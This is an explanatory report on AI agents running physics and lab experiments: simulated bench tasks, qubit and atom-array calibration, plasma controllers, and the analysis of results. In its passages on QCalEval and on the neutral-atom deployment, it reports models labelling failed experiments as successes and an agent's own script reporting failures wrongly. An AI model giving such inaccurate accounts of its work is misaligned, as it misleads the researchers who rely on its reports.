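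A spring's stiffness can be measured by putting at least four different loads on a tray hanging from it, reading the pointer against a ruler each time, and finding the slope of force plotted against extension. The agent names a weight and the tray, and the tool sets the weight down. At that instant the spring has not yet stretched for the new load, so the tray drops, overshoots and bounces.

A weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k settles at an extension of x = mg/k. Until friction damps the motion, the tray swings between no extra extension and 2x. With 100 grams on a spring of 25 newtons per metre, x is 39 mm, so a camera could record the pointer anywhere between 0 and 78 mm.

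The agent took its picture while the tray was still bouncing. It may well have read the pointer correctly in that frame, and the arithmetic afterwards is easy, but the tolerance was 2% and the rules allowed only readings from a tray at rest. The agent had only one submission, so it could not try again. Two pictures a second apart would have shown that the tray was still moving.

Gao and colleagues argue that the handout had this effect because agents followed its steps without adapting to what was happening on the bench. Human readers presumably didn't need the instructions to mention bouncing, because anyone who has hung something on a spring knows to wait for it to stop.

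### Reading a dial through a camera

These models generally struggle to read a moving pointer. For *Lost in Motion* (2026), Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues filmed a round dial, a straight scale and a vernier while a testing machine moved them at known speeds. A vernier has a second, sliding scale with slightly different spacing, and the reader gets the last digit by finding the one pair of lines that match up. The 54 videos show only steady movement in one direction, or one change of direction halfway through.

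The team asked GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash for readings over time. To pass, a model needed an average error of no more than 5% and a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true movement. GPT-5.4 passed in two settings of the straight gauge, and every other combination failed. Yet all four models read a digital clock in the corner of the video almost perfectly.

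The models' readings typically stayed flat while the pointer moved, or jumped in steps. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models sample a few moments of the video and repeat the last value in between. The true values came from people marking ten frames per video, with straight-line interpolation between them. The resulting uncertainty is below 0.5% of the range, far too small to explain the models' errors.

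Physicists usually wait for a pointer to settle, so this test is harsher than most bench work. The models tested are also several releases old, and developers have since worked on the problem directly. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced gauge reading in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model for robots, after its partner Boston Dynamics had shown the need for it. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the successor also reads digital displays, rulers and liquid thermometers. Google tested it on ten types of instrument and ranks it first in its own comparison. An experimenter would also want to know how often it misreads a digit, because in EmbodiedLab a single wrong digit often ruined a run.

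### What robots do in real laboratories

EmbodiedLab is a simulated benchmark from HexaFuture, a company that works on robot agents and presents the benchmark as a place to train them. HexaFuture therefore has an interest in concluding that handling apparatus is the bottleneck and that practice in its simulator can fix it. Its researchers have also run physics experiments on a real robot, but only as demonstrations on selected tasks.

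Laboratories mostly avoid the problem by connecting instruments by cable, so that no camera has to read a dial, and by giving robots standard objects in known positions. On 27 August 2026 Anthropic announced the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for agents to control laboratory equipment, developed with the Janelia research campus in Virginia. Each device gets a driver, which is software that accepts simple commands such as "read" to get the temperature or "write" to change it. The driver also contains notes in ordinary language about things a program cannot discover by itself, such as the weight of a robot arm, and uses them to generate a reference file that includes the device's safety limits. Users can write the notes themselves or let an agent interview them.

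A member of Anthropic's staff told Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, that equipment without a programming interface cannot connect directly. This is a serious restriction in physics, where much of the apparatus is old or home-made, but laboratories can sometimes work around it. *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the first trials by the technology company noze, describes how a team at Carnegie Mellon University connected a plate reader that had only an on-screen control panel. The team also set up six faults on purpose. In one the emergency stop was on, and in others the plate was absent or turned the wrong way. Each time, the system refused to start the movement.

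Most of the trials were in biology and chemistry. The main physics example comes from QuEra, which builds quantum computers from single atoms. Its laser has to hold its frequency to about one part in a trillion, and sometimes loses it. According to noze, QuEra's hand-written recovery program succeeded 58% of the time. Claude rewrote the program over a night of unattended trials on the live laser, and the new version recovered the laser in 695 of 700 attempts. But when the hardware developed a fault, Claude could not diagnose it. QuEra said this was because Claude understood the equipment through its programs and not through the physical object.

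elmerdata.ai, in *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a blog post written with ChatGPT's help, compares the partners' own reports with Anthropic's version and finds differences. Anthropic gave several months as the time QuEra's team had spent on the old program, while QuEra gave two to three weeks. In another trial, at the start-up Tetsuwan Scientific, a camera spotted bubbles in a tube and the agent arranged for a centrifuge to remove them. Anthropic described the agent finding the centrifuge on the network and sending it commands. In Tetsuwan's account, the system messaged a person, who carried the plate to the centrifuge and later carried it back.

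The trial at Genentech, a biotechnology company, is the closest real counterpart to the bouncing spring. Claude had to find the best speeds for a machine to draw up and dispense water and a protein solution to match an expert's results. It chose about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the protein solution, which Genentech's specialists thought reasonable. When the machine failed to pick up a pipette tip, Claude recovered without help.

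Then the protein solution foamed. Bubbles change the volume a pipette draws up and interfere with the sensors that find the liquid's surface. According to noze, Claude responded to the error by trying again in the same well with different settings. Retrying is a good first response to most software errors, but here it stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. The researchers told Claude that bubbles had caused the error and that it should move to a clean well and mix less. It did so for the rest of the run, and the lesson went into a set of reusable instructions.

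Anthropic itself reported that Genentech's researchers had to guide Claude to see the errors as physical failures and not software bugs. It explained that Claude learns about the physical world through text and images, so its spatial and physical reasoning still needs an expert's supervision. *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) also notes that human experts had to step in. The example concerns a protein assay, but the knowledge Claude lacked was about fluids, and a low-temperature physicist could easily describe a similar case involving a leaking seal.

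### What Harry Collins saw

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure and had recently been announced by a Canadian defence laboratory. Although the principle was known and the designs were published, no laboratory built a working laser from written sources alone. Every team that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already built one, and talking to a well-informed go-between who had never made one work was not enough.

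Sometimes the people with the skill could not have written it down, because they did not know which details mattered. The wire from the laser's large capacitor to its upper electrode had to be short. Some early builders kept it short by copying the capacitor's awkward position from a working laser, before anyone understood why the position mattered.

His later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), is about a measurement. The quality factor, Q, describes how slowly a struck object stops ringing. If it vibrates at frequency f and its amplitude takes a time τ to fall to 37%, then

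Q = πfτ.

A crystal that rings at 50,000 vibrations per second with a quality factor (Q) of 100 million takes more than ten minutes to fade to 37% of its starting amplitude. Builders of gravitational-wave detectors wanted materials with a Q this high for their mirrors. Physicists in Moscow had reported a Q of several hundred million for sapphire at room temperature, but for about 20 years no Western group could reproduce it.

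Anything that drains energy from the crystal lowers the result. The losses add up as

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(everything else).

If the crystal's own Q is 400 million and friction in its suspension would by itself limit Q to 100 million, the experimenter measures 80 million. This systematic error always lowers the measured Q, and a group that gets 80 million every time has good reason to think that the Moscow result was wrong.

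A group at the University of Glasgow finally matched the Russian values in 1999, after working alongside a visitor from the Moscow group. Among other things, he taught them to grease the fine thread that held the crystal, which he sometimes did by drawing it across the bridge of his nose. Working with him also convinced them that he was a careful experimenter and that the high values were real, so they kept going when their own results came out low.

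Collins gave several reasons why papers leave out this sort of knowledge. People sometimes keep a trick to themselves. More often they don't realise that the reader needs it, or find it much easier to show than to describe. They use some of this knowledge without noticing, and nobody can fully spell out other parts of it, like the ability to form a grammatical sentence.

### Whether a simulator can teach it

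One view is that such skill has to come from working with the real apparatus, ideally next to somebody who already has it. Collins's cases support this, and the handout result in EmbodiedLab seems to as well, since written instructions didn't help agents that could not handle the bench. But Astra failed because it couldn't pick things up reliably, even though it had most of the facts, whereas the laser builders had the manual skill and lacked a fact about a wire.

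The opposing view is that agents can get enough practice from simulators and recordings. Gao and colleagues argue that EmbodiedLab could train agents to handle apparatus and read instruments carefully, because every reset creates a new experiment and scoring is automatic, but they present no model trained this way. Their best evidence comes from another part of the study, where they took short movement sequences, such as grasping, carrying and pressing, from successful runs by the GPT and Claude agents and gave them to the four weaker agents as ready-made code. DeepSeek's success on the measurement tasks rose from 13% to 40%, Kimi's rose from 20% to 33%, and the other two gained 10 percentage points each.

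So some practical skill can be written down, at least as code for the same arm in the same simulator. But even with that code, none of the four agents matched Opus 5.5, which reached 53% without it. The four often stopped before they had enough readings. Nobody has tested whether the code would help the three strongest agents.

General models are also getting better at controlling robots without special training. In tests by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a chat model could, on a good run, write its own tools and lift a plate from a counter onto a stove. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model scored 0.389 on the team's set of robot tasks, compared with 0.115 for the older Opus 4. The team still rated reliability as a problem, but if this trend continues, AI will probably overcome its weakness in gripping and placing objects first. These tasks are repetitive, a camera can usually show whether the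 grip held, and developers can run as many simulated attempts as they will pay for.

An experimenter also has to know what could be wrong with the particular apparatus, and a simulator can include only the faults its designers know about. EmbodiedLab includes many realistic ones, such as slack in adjustment knobs, thermometers that lag and heat that leaks into the room. But no simulator written in 1990 would have included losses from a badly greased thread, because the Western groups that needed that information did not have it.

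Simulators can get the size of even known effects wrong. Tetsuwan ran 9,143 automated dispenses to study pipetting precision and found that about a third of the variation came from liquid evaporating at the edges of the plates, according to elmerdata.ai. The company knew about evaporation but was surprised by how much it mattered. If its engineers had written a simulator beforehand, they would probably have made the effect too small, and an agent trained in it would have learned to ignore evaporation.

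Recordings can do better than simulators on this point. A video of a working TEA laser would have shown where the capacitor sat, whether or not the person filming knew it mattered, and a model could copy the position as the British physicists did. But video doesn't record what the hands feel, such as the resistance of a screw about to strip its thread. Laboratories also rarely film their failures, so a model would see the right position without seeing what happens in the wrong one.

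The Genentech episode suggests that an agent may sometimes be able to rely on other people's hands-on experience instead of its own. One remark from a person who recognised foam corrected Claude's behaviour for the rest of the run. An agent that asks an experienced technician the right questions could collect many such remarks, which is roughly the purpose of the interviews for the Model Hardware Standard. This works for knowledge that people would share if asked, but not for habits they don't know they have.

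For established techniques, a mixture of simulated practice, recordings and advice will probably be enough. New apparatus is harder because at first nobody has the skill to record. Someone has to build it, get implausible results and find out why, and an agent can take part only if it has access to the real equipment for long enough to make mistakes. Collins suggested that experimenters report how difficult a measurement was and how long it took them to get it right, which would help both people and machines. A group that has failed for two months would then know whether to doubt the published value or keep adjusting the thread.

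## Calibrating live instruments that drift

Superconducting qubits are close to the best case for an AI agent in a physics laboratory because they require little of the physical handling involved in ordinary bench work. The agent still has to decide what to measure, judge whether each result is good enough, and keep up with a chip whose properties drift during the work.

### Four steps to a working qubit

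A superconducting qubit has separate energy levels, like an atom, and physicists use the lowest two as 0 and 1. Fabrication varies slightly, so qubits made to the same design behave differently, and someone has to measure each one before using it.

The experimenter starts with the resonator, a neighbouring circuit used to read out the qubit. As the pulse frequency is swept, the returning signal dips at the one frequency where the resonator responds strongly. Too strong a pulse also excites the qubit and shifts the dip, so the experimenter varies the power as well to find a safe level.

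The next step is to find the qubit's frequency. The electronics send a pulse to the qubit and then a readout pulse to the resonator, repeating this with the qubit pulse at a range of frequencies. When the pulse's frequency matches the qubit's, it lifts the qubit from 0 to 1, and the resonator's dip moves. For one qubit that Yankelevich and colleagues measured, the frequencies matched at 3.803 GHz, and the dip moved by 0.17 MHz from 7,293 MHz, about one part in 43,000.

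The third step sets the pulse strength. If A₀ is the strength that flips the qubit completely, a pulse of strength A flips it with probability

P = sin²(πA/2A₀).

As the pulse amplitude A increases, the signal rises and falls, and the first peak gives A₀, the amplitude that flips the qubit. A pulse 5% stronger than A₀ fails to flip it about 0.6% of the time.

Finally, the experimenter measures how long the state lasts. They put the qubit in 1, wait, read it, and repeat with longer waits. The chance of still finding 1 falls as e^(−t/T₁), which gives the lifetime T₁. A similar sequence with two half-strength pulses gives T₂, the time for which the qubit keeps the timing relation, or phase, between 0 and 1 that quantum computing depends on. The two are linked by

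1/T₂ = 1/(2T₁) + 1/T_φ,

where T_φ describes the other disturbances to the phase. The same qubit had a T₁ of 32.1 microseconds and a T₂ of 59.3, so T₂ was close to its ceiling of 64. T_φ then works out at 775 microseconds, with an uncertainty of 542, because it comes from subtracting two nearly equal numbers.

Each calibration step uses settings from the one before, so drift in an early setting spoils the later ones. If the qubit's frequency moves by 85 kHz and nobody corrects for it, the phase is wrong by 31 degrees after a microsecond.

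### A chip that nobody had measured

The MIT group gave these measurements to an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It used the group's own control software and could see the plots, raw data and logs. The researchers had spent several months finding out what else it needed, and ended up writing a guide to each measurement with template code, the calibrations that must come first, common physical reasons for failure, and example plots of good and bad results.

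The chip held six separate qubits, four with fixed frequencies and two tunable. The agent started with the design targets but had to measure the real values. It found all six resonators, although their dips were small compared with the variations in the background. It then worked through 40 target measurements on the four fixed-frequency qubits, and the researchers stepped in to improve only four of those measurements.

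That is a good result on real hardware, though the chip was an easy one. The group uses this design to check its fabrication and equipment, the measurements are standard, and the qubits do not interact. The researchers who judged the results also built the system, and they report no separate human measurement of the same qubits to compare with the other 36 results.

OpenAI published the case study, and two of its five authors work there. The MIT authors built the system and ran the experiments, while the OpenAI authors advised on the agent and commented on the text. The study had no control group and gives only rough human times for comparison, about a day for a set of fixed-frequency qubits and a week for a set of tunable ones. It gives no total time for the agent, but the researchers' impression is that agents take longer than experienced people even when they succeed. Academic work without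 OpenAI also suggests that language models can do this kind of work. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Superconducting Qubit Experiments* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a language model characterised resonators and reproduced a published qubit measurement.

### The faint curve

The tunable qubit went less well. A current through the chip changes the qubit's frequency. Physicists usually describe this effect in terms of magnetic flux, and the experimenter has to map frequency against flux. The qubit appears as a thin curve on a two-dimensional plot, and on this chip much of the curve was faint.

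After several scans that showed only noise, the agent found the top of the curve. It tried to get a clearer scan, then stopped and reported that the feature was too faint to fit well. A researcher told it to cover a wider range of flux and suggested settings. The agent took a finer scan, checked each slice for a peak without being asked, and accepted the result.

The scan was not good enough. Such scans save time by covering only a narrow band around the predicted curve, and the researcher pointed out that the real curve had probably left the band at larger flux. The agent then ran wider scans at larger flux, found clear features, corrected the prediction and produced a map that the researcher accepted.

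Even that map contained two unexpected features, an unknown resonance crossing near 4.8 GHz and an asymmetry that is probably physical. Yankelevich and colleagues say it takes experience to judge whether such features matter to the experiment and whether anyone could identify their cause.

They also report that agents often seem to lack experimental intuition, so they pursue a wrong line of investigation or miss an obvious physical reason for a failure. Agents do very well when the signal is strong and the qubits behave as expected. The group now uses them routinely, partly because they can take measurements overnight.

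### Seeing success in a plot

Language models often accept bad scans. *QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 243 sets of calibration plots, mostly from superconducting qubits and atoms held by lasers. The models had to describe each plot, state the outcome, judge whether any fitted curve was reliable, extract numbers and diagnose the problem.

The best general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 72.3 out of 100. Scores for describing the plots reached 90.9, but no general model scored above 57.2 on deciding whether the outcome was normal, badly set up, anomalous or a sign of faulty apparatus. Across all the models, 60.7% of the plots from badly chosen settings were labelled as expected behaviour. In 85% of their wrong diagnoses, the models called a failed experiment a success.

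Examples helped the strongest models a great deal. Seeing one labelled plot for each possible outcome beforehand raised Claude Opus 4.6's diagnosis score from 60.5 to 89.4 and Gemini's from 71.2 to 89.8. So part of the gap came from missing knowledge, which the MIT group supplies in its guides. Several open-weight models, however, got worse with examples.

The models date from early 2026, and newer ones probably score higher, since the MIT group has seen agents improve at reading plots with each generation. Only 57 of the 243 samples came from real hardware. NVIDIA led the study and used it to present its own specialised model, which averaged 74.7.

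More reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026), from another MIT group, tested three models on data from diamond sensors, in which a defect in the crystal responds to magnetic fields. With more reasoning effort, the models generally got better at detecting an offset left by an earlier calibration. But when they had to judge whether a plot showed a resonance with only the pulse sequence as context, more effort led to more false detections. Making the models first calculate the expected size of the signal, as physicists roughly do before trusting a bump in a plot, kept false detections rare at every level of effort.

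### 3.6 minutes at a time

Once the agent had calibrated the tunable qubit at one flux value, the MIT researchers had it set up a loop to measure coherence times across a range of flux. The loop took 200 measurements in 12 hours, or 3.6 minutes each. Ordinary software ran the loop while the agent monitored it and then investigated the points that had failed. Because the measurements ran one after another, a faster model or a hundred agents would not have shortened the run.

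Suppose a new multi-qubit chip needs 3,000 measurements at the same pace. The readings alone would take 180 hours, or seven and a half days. If the whole calibration now takes three months, perfect agents could make it at most about 12 times faster without changing the measurements. Most of the three months goes on writing code, interpreting results and repeating work, so agents could save a lot of time before reaching that limit.

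Weak signals make the limit worse. A signal four times fainter needs 16 times as many readings, so a 3.6-minute measurement would take nearly an hour.

Meanwhile the apparatus drifts. Take a qubit frequency that scatters by 10 kHz after one minute of averaging and drifts steadily by 0.5 kHz a minute. After t minutes the scatter has fallen to 10/√t, but the average describes the frequency at the middle of the run, so it lags the present value by 0.25t. These are the errors in kHz:

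| Minutes of averaging | Scatter | Lag from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.25 | 10.0 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 2.25 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 10.1 |

Nine minutes is about the best choice, and forty minutes is no better than one minute. An experimenter can do better by also fitting the drift, but only if the drift is steady.

Most simulators let an agent ignore drift because simulated time stands still between commands. *Self-Specializing Vision-Language Transmon Chip Calibration in a Physics-Grounded Environment* (Tripathy and Krishnan, 2026) presents a simulator in which every measurement takes a realistic amount of time and the chip ages meanwhile. Finding a resonator takes about 21 seconds, while one two-dimensional scan for a two-qubit operation takes about 8 minutes, so a steady drift goes 23 times further during the scan. Because the chip also changes while being scanned, the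 pattern comes out slanted and smeared, which makes the fit worse. Over six rounds on the same simulated chip, an agent that kept written notes on how that chip behaved raised its worst score for the quality of the operation from 0.678 to 0.787, where 1 is perfect.

### 112 qubits in under five hours

One way round the time limit is to measure several qubits at once. *Vibe Calibration* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) did this on a 112-qubit processor in Beijing, with an agent built on a fine-tuned open-weight Qwen model. The control software grouped the qubits that it could safely measure together, and the agent submitted measurements one group at a time.

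The researchers had first worked with the agent on a single qubit, then on a 16-qubit chip, and turned what they learned into written decision trees. Each step has a numerical test. For example, the agent saves a new setting only if the fitted curve explains more than 90% of the variation in the data. If a result is ambiguous, the agent returns to an earlier step.

| | Expert | Agent |
|---|---|---|
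| Time for the chip | 18–24 hours (estimated) | 4.7 hours |
| Qubits with a valid T₁ | 112 | 108 |
| Qubits with a valid T₂ | 110 | 102 |
| Median T₁ | 95.7 μs | 96.2 μs |
| Median T₂ | 14.4 μs | 7.9 μs |

The 4.7 hours include time for somebody to reconnect cables by hand. The expert's time for the whole chip is an estimate, but Xu and colleagues timed one expert on 16 of the qubits. The expert took 3.8 hours and the agent took 0.6, and their results agreed within uncertainty on 14 of the 16. So the agent is faster, mostly because it works without pauses and judges each result in under a second.

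T₂ is where the agent did worse. These qubits are tunable, and their frequency varies with the flux Φ roughly as

f = f_max √cos(πΦ/Φ₀),

where Φ₀ is the natural unit of flux. The curve is flat at the top, so an expert sets each qubit exactly there, at what physicists call the sweet spot. For a 4 GHz qubit, flux noise of a hundred-thousandth of Φ₀ moves the frequency by about 1 Hz at the top. At Φ = 0.05Φ₀ the same noise moves it by about 10 kHz, although the qubit's frequency there is less than 1% lower. The agent set the flux only approximately, and the median T₂ came out at little more than half the expert's.

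Xu and colleagues correctly attribute this to the choice of operating point, not a defect of the chip. But a reader who took 7.9 microseconds as the chip's T₂ would badly underestimate it. The agent's tests could not catch the problem because they checked the quality of each fit, not whether the qubit was at the right operating point. In the 16-qubit comparison, a statistical test found no difference in T₂ between expert and agent. With so few qubits, that is weak evidence that the two are equal, and the figures for the whole chip suggest they are not.

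The trial was also a mild test of drift. Over 72 hours, the median qubit frequency moved by 85 kHz, less than the difference of about 120 kHz between repeated calibrations with the power switched off in between. The agent also calibrated only the individual qubits and not the operations that link them, which are the harder part of preparing a quantum computer.

### Ninety days of upkeep

Keeping an apparatus running is a different job from calibrating a chip once. *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes 90 days of upkeep on a machine that holds individual rubidium atoms in focused laser beams and controls them with other lasers. The team has to recalibrate it repeatedly because lasers drift in frequency and mirrors shift.

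One regular task is aligning a beam on the atoms. The beam slightly changes each atom's frequency, so the agent can map the light across the array by measuring that change row by row and column by column. It then moves a motorised mirror a small step, checks that the mirror moved, and measures again, repeating these steps until the beam is well centred.

The agent ran on versions of the Chinese model GLM and followed written procedures that the experimenters reviewed. Separate software, not the model, enforced safety limits, such as how far the mirror could move in one step. The agent had to stop and ask when a check failed or an action exceeded its authority. The experimenters set the goals and gave the instructions that started each job.

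The system logged 877 jobs, nearly ten a day, ranging from a single reading to a full round of maintenance. The measuring software gave each job a verdict by fixed rules. A job was "accepted" if it passed every check, "warning or inconclusive" if it returned a value that missed a criterion or could not be judged, "failed" if it produced no acceptable value, and "not judged" if no verdict was recorded. These categories describe the measurements, so a high acceptance rate would not show that the agent made good decisions. Guo and colleagues state that they ran no controlled comparison with ordinary operation on decision quality, human effort or speed. The deployment shows that an agent can do this work under supervision for three months, but not that it saves time.

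Before one experiment, the agent found the cooling laser 107 MHz from its proper frequency, where anything over 30 MHz counts as abnormal. Without being asked, it took a second reading seven seconds later and found the laser 565 MHz off. The other lasers' frequencies had not changed. The agent could not have worked out the cause from the two readings, so it stopped and asked the experimenter, who explained that somebody had been adjusting the laser by hand.

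In another case, the agent wrote its own analysis script and sometimes reported a failed experiment when only the curve fit had failed. The team made the agent use the laboratory's existing program, which retries a fit from different starting values, and the agent's decisions became more consistent.

An agent can also help when a standard method stops working. In *Large Language Model Steering of Acousto-Optic Tweezer Arrays* (2026), a language model advised experimenters on evening out a 10 × 10 grid of laser spots. Correcting whole rows and columns eventually stopped helping because it can't fix a single odd spot. The model then steered the team to a method that measures how the spots respond to small changes in the controls and allows for drift. The unevenness fell from 20.3% to 1.57% in 30 rounds, with a person involved at every step.

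### Controllers built for one machine

Specialised controllers already do better than people when a system drifts too fast to pause for recalibration or has too many settings to tune by hand. *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025), from Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind, describes one for Google's Willow chip. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score for good outcomes. The score comes from error correction, the constant checks that a quantum computer runs on its own qubits.

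The controller makes tiny changes to more than a thousand settings at once, counts how often the checks report an error, and shifts the settings toward the versions with fewer reports. Each check depends on about 300 of the settings, so the controller can work out which changes helped. When the team deliberately drifted some settings, the controller cut the error rate of the protected quantum state by 24% and made it 2.4 times more stable, compared with fixed settings. Also adjusting the software that interprets the checks raised the gain in stability to 3.5 times. On a chip that experts had already tuned as well as they could, the controller removed about 20% of the remaining errors.

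Google's record results started from traditional calibration and expert tuning, so Quantum Computing Report, a trade publication, went too far when it wrote that the system eliminates both. The controller could, however, also recover from scrambled settings. Its small trial changes cause some errors themselves, which is another limitation for long computations. This did not matter in the experiments because every run started afresh.

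Plasma control is harder because good data are scarce. A tokamak confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, and controllers trained by reinforcement learning have already shaped plasmas and avoided some instabilities on real machines. In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) tackled the more difficult problem of controlling how temperature and rotation vary across the plasma. They trained a model of the plasma on about 16,000 past runs of the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, then used it to train the controller. Each run lasts four or five seconds, so more than a decade of runs provides only about 20 hours of data.

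The past data had also been carefully processed after each run, while a live controller gets noisier estimates. Sonker and colleagues therefore trained a second network to make the clean data resemble the live signal. In simulated tests with live-style data, the rotation controller scored −405 with this step and −1,032 without it, where zero is perfect.

The team got two runs on the real machine. The rotation controller had a typical error of 27 km/s against an average target of 139 km/s, or 20%. The temperature controller was off by 52%, in a run where the temperature was already climbing steeply when it took over. Machine time is scarce, and two runs are too few to judge the controllers by. Sonker and colleagues call them demonstrations. The controllers' training also did not include failing sensors or heaters, which are common in practice.

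Language models could not do this job as they stand, because they take several seconds to answer and the plasma would be gone by then. Their advantage is flexibility. *Large Language Models for Human-Machine Collaborative Particle Accelerator Tuning through Natural Language* (Kaiser, Eichler and Lauscher, 2024) notes that the best tuning algorithms need an expert to set them up for every new task, and shows that a language model could tune part of an accelerator from a plain-text request.

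### Faults that nobody listed

Most of these successes are in routine upkeep, where someone already knows what a good result looks like and what usually goes wrong. Facilities are dividing the work accordingly. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), based on experience at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago, assigns repeatable calibration, measurement and quality checks to agents and leaves unexpected observations and interpretation to scientists. At the Advanced Light Source in California, whose control system has more than 230,000 variables, a language-model assistant can find the right ones, fetch past data, and write and run scripts. But according to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (2025), operators there often turn to specialists for troubleshooting because knowledge of the subsystems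 is spread among many people.

Agents can diagnose faults from a known list. *Onnes* (2026) tested them on a simulated refrigerator of the kind that cools quantum chips, with six types of fault. Three of these give similar thermometer readings and differ only in gas flow and pressure. Without any examples, an agent detected faults as well as conventional machine learning. It needed six chosen examples and a vote among several of its own answers to identify the type of fault equally well. The MIT group also found that listing possible physical failures in its guides made agents noticeably better.

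*Onnes* drew all its faults from those six types, however, so it can't show how an agent would handle a fault of another type. Some designers avoid relying on the language model for diagnosis. *Towards an Autonomous AI Steward for Large-Scale Physics Experiments* (2026) proposes a separate program to trace a cascade of alarms back to its cause. The agent then looks up remedies in the laboratory's records and passes them to the operator.

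The four qubits that the agent in Beijing failed to calibrate are a small example of where AI still falls short. The agent dropped them because they did not pass its checks, which is better than recording wrong values. But the expert got a valid T₁ for all 112 qubits, so those four were measurable.

Real faults can be much harder to trace. Yankelevich and colleagues describe a microscopic defect that suddenly appears on a chip and interacts with a qubit, so a measurement that worked one day fails the next. Finding the cause may mean redoing steps from dozens of measurements earlier. At 3.6 minutes each, 36 steps take more than two hours, and testing six possible causes that way would take 13 hours. An experienced physicist who suspects the right cause first saves most of a day, and an agent can't make up that time with more computing.

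## Turning readings into a result that can be trusted

A working, correctly set apparatus produces files of voltages, counts or arrival times, which physicists must then turn into a number with an uncertainty. When software runs the instruments, AI agents make far more mistakes in this analysis than in taking the readings.

Suppose a detector records 1,000 flashes in an hour with a radioactive sample in place. With the sample removed, it records 200 in an hour, so about 800 came from the sample. Tests with a source of known strength show that the detector catches 80% of decays, give or take 4 percentage points, so the sample had about 800/0.8 = 1,000 decays in that hour.

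The uncertainty has two parts. A count of N scatters by about √N, so the difference between the two counts scatters by √1,200, or about 35, which becomes 43 after dividing by 0.8. The detector's efficiency is uncertain by 5%, which contributes another 50. Combined in quadrature, these give a result of 1,000 ± 66. Counting for ten hours would cut the 43 to 14 but leave the 50 unchanged, so the total would fall only to 52. An analyst who forgot the efficiency would report 800 ± 35, which looks more precise but is 200 too low.

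### Good measurements, weak analysis

Q-DevBench, the benchmark that Cai and colleagues built from recorded laboratory data, tests both stages. Its 37 tasks come from condensed-matter research at MIT, the University of Washington, Boston College and elsewhere, on materials such as twisted graphene, magnets and superconductors. In 18 tasks the agent measures how a device conducts electricity, and in 17 it studies surface images made with a fine probe. The other two involve calibrating a thermometer and choosing between physical models. The team ran ten combinations of model and agent software five times on each task, for 1,850 runs.

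A language model marked each run against criteria that physicists had checked. Agents met 70–83% of the criteria for measurement, such as finding the right instruments and running a sensible sweep, but only 28–46% of the criteria for analysis, such as choosing the right formula and extracting the right number. Mistakes in quantitative analysis made up 36% of what the agents missed, while mistakes in operating the instruments made up about 1.5%.

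Cai and colleagues then gave nine of the ten agents a clean set of recorded data and asked only for the analysis. All nine improved. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.46 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 means meeting every analysis criterion, and GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 0.44 to 0.81. So these models could often do the analysis but did it badly at the end of a measurement session.

The comparison can't show exactly why, because several things changed at once. The agents no longer had to keep track of a long record of instrument commands, and they could use ordinary file and command-line tools, which the full benchmark had forbidden. They also received data that a physicist had chosen to collect, over a range the physicist thought useful. In the full benchmark, an agent that measured the wrong range had to analyse the data it got. Even with this help, the best agents missed about a fifth of the criteria.

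In two pairs of runs with the same model, extra reasoning effort raised the average score by only about 0.1 on a four-point scale, which could be chance. The type of question mattered much more. The average score rose from 1.88 to 3.07 on 47 further tasks that Cai and colleagues had software write from published papers. They think these tasks ask narrower questions and need fewer judgements that build on one another.

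The models date from early 2026 or before, and current ones would almost certainly do better. But the virtual instruments do not reproduce drift or hysteresis, so the agents rarely had to decide how long to wait or how many readings to average. The marking is also uncertain. A second language model re-marked 207 of the runs, giving the same score 79% of the time and slightly more generous scores overall. Human markers have not yet done a broad check.

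### Where the fit begins and ends

In one Q-DevBench task, the analysis can go wrong even if every reading is correct. The agent has to find the temperature of the Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless (BKT) transition, at which a thin film stops being a superconductor.

Small whirlpools of current, called vortices, form in the film in pairs that turn in opposite directions. Below the transition, the pairs stay together unless a current pulls them apart. Vortices that have come apart drift across the film and produce a voltage, which follows a power law:

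V ∝ I^a, with a = 1 + πJ/kT.

Here J measures how strongly the film resists disturbances to its superconducting state, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. According to theory, the pairs separate by themselves when J falls to 2kT/π. Putting this into the formula gives a = 3, so the agent has to measure voltage against current at several temperatures, find a at each one, and work out the temperature at which a equals 3.

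On a graph of log V against log I, a power law is a straight line with slope a. Real curves bend at both ends. At small currents, a few stray vortices add ordinary resistance, which flattens the curve. At large currents, the film heats up, which makes the curve steeper. Take an invented film with

V = 0.02 I + I^a (1 + 0.005 I²),

where I is in microamps and V in microvolts. Let the true a be exactly 3 at 2.30 kelvin and fall by 0.2 for every 0.1 K of warming. The table gives the slope that an analyst would find by drawing a line between the two ends of each range of current:

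| Temperature (K) | 0.3–1 µA | 1–3 µA | 3–10 µA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 3.17 | 3.42 | 3.70 |
| 2.2 | 3.01 | 3.22 | 3.50 |
| 2.3 | 2.85 | 3.02 | 3.30 |
| 2.4 | 2.69 | 2.82 | 3.10 |
| 2.5 | 2.51 | 2.62 | 2.90 |
| Slope reaches 3 at | 2.21 | 2.31 | 2.45 |

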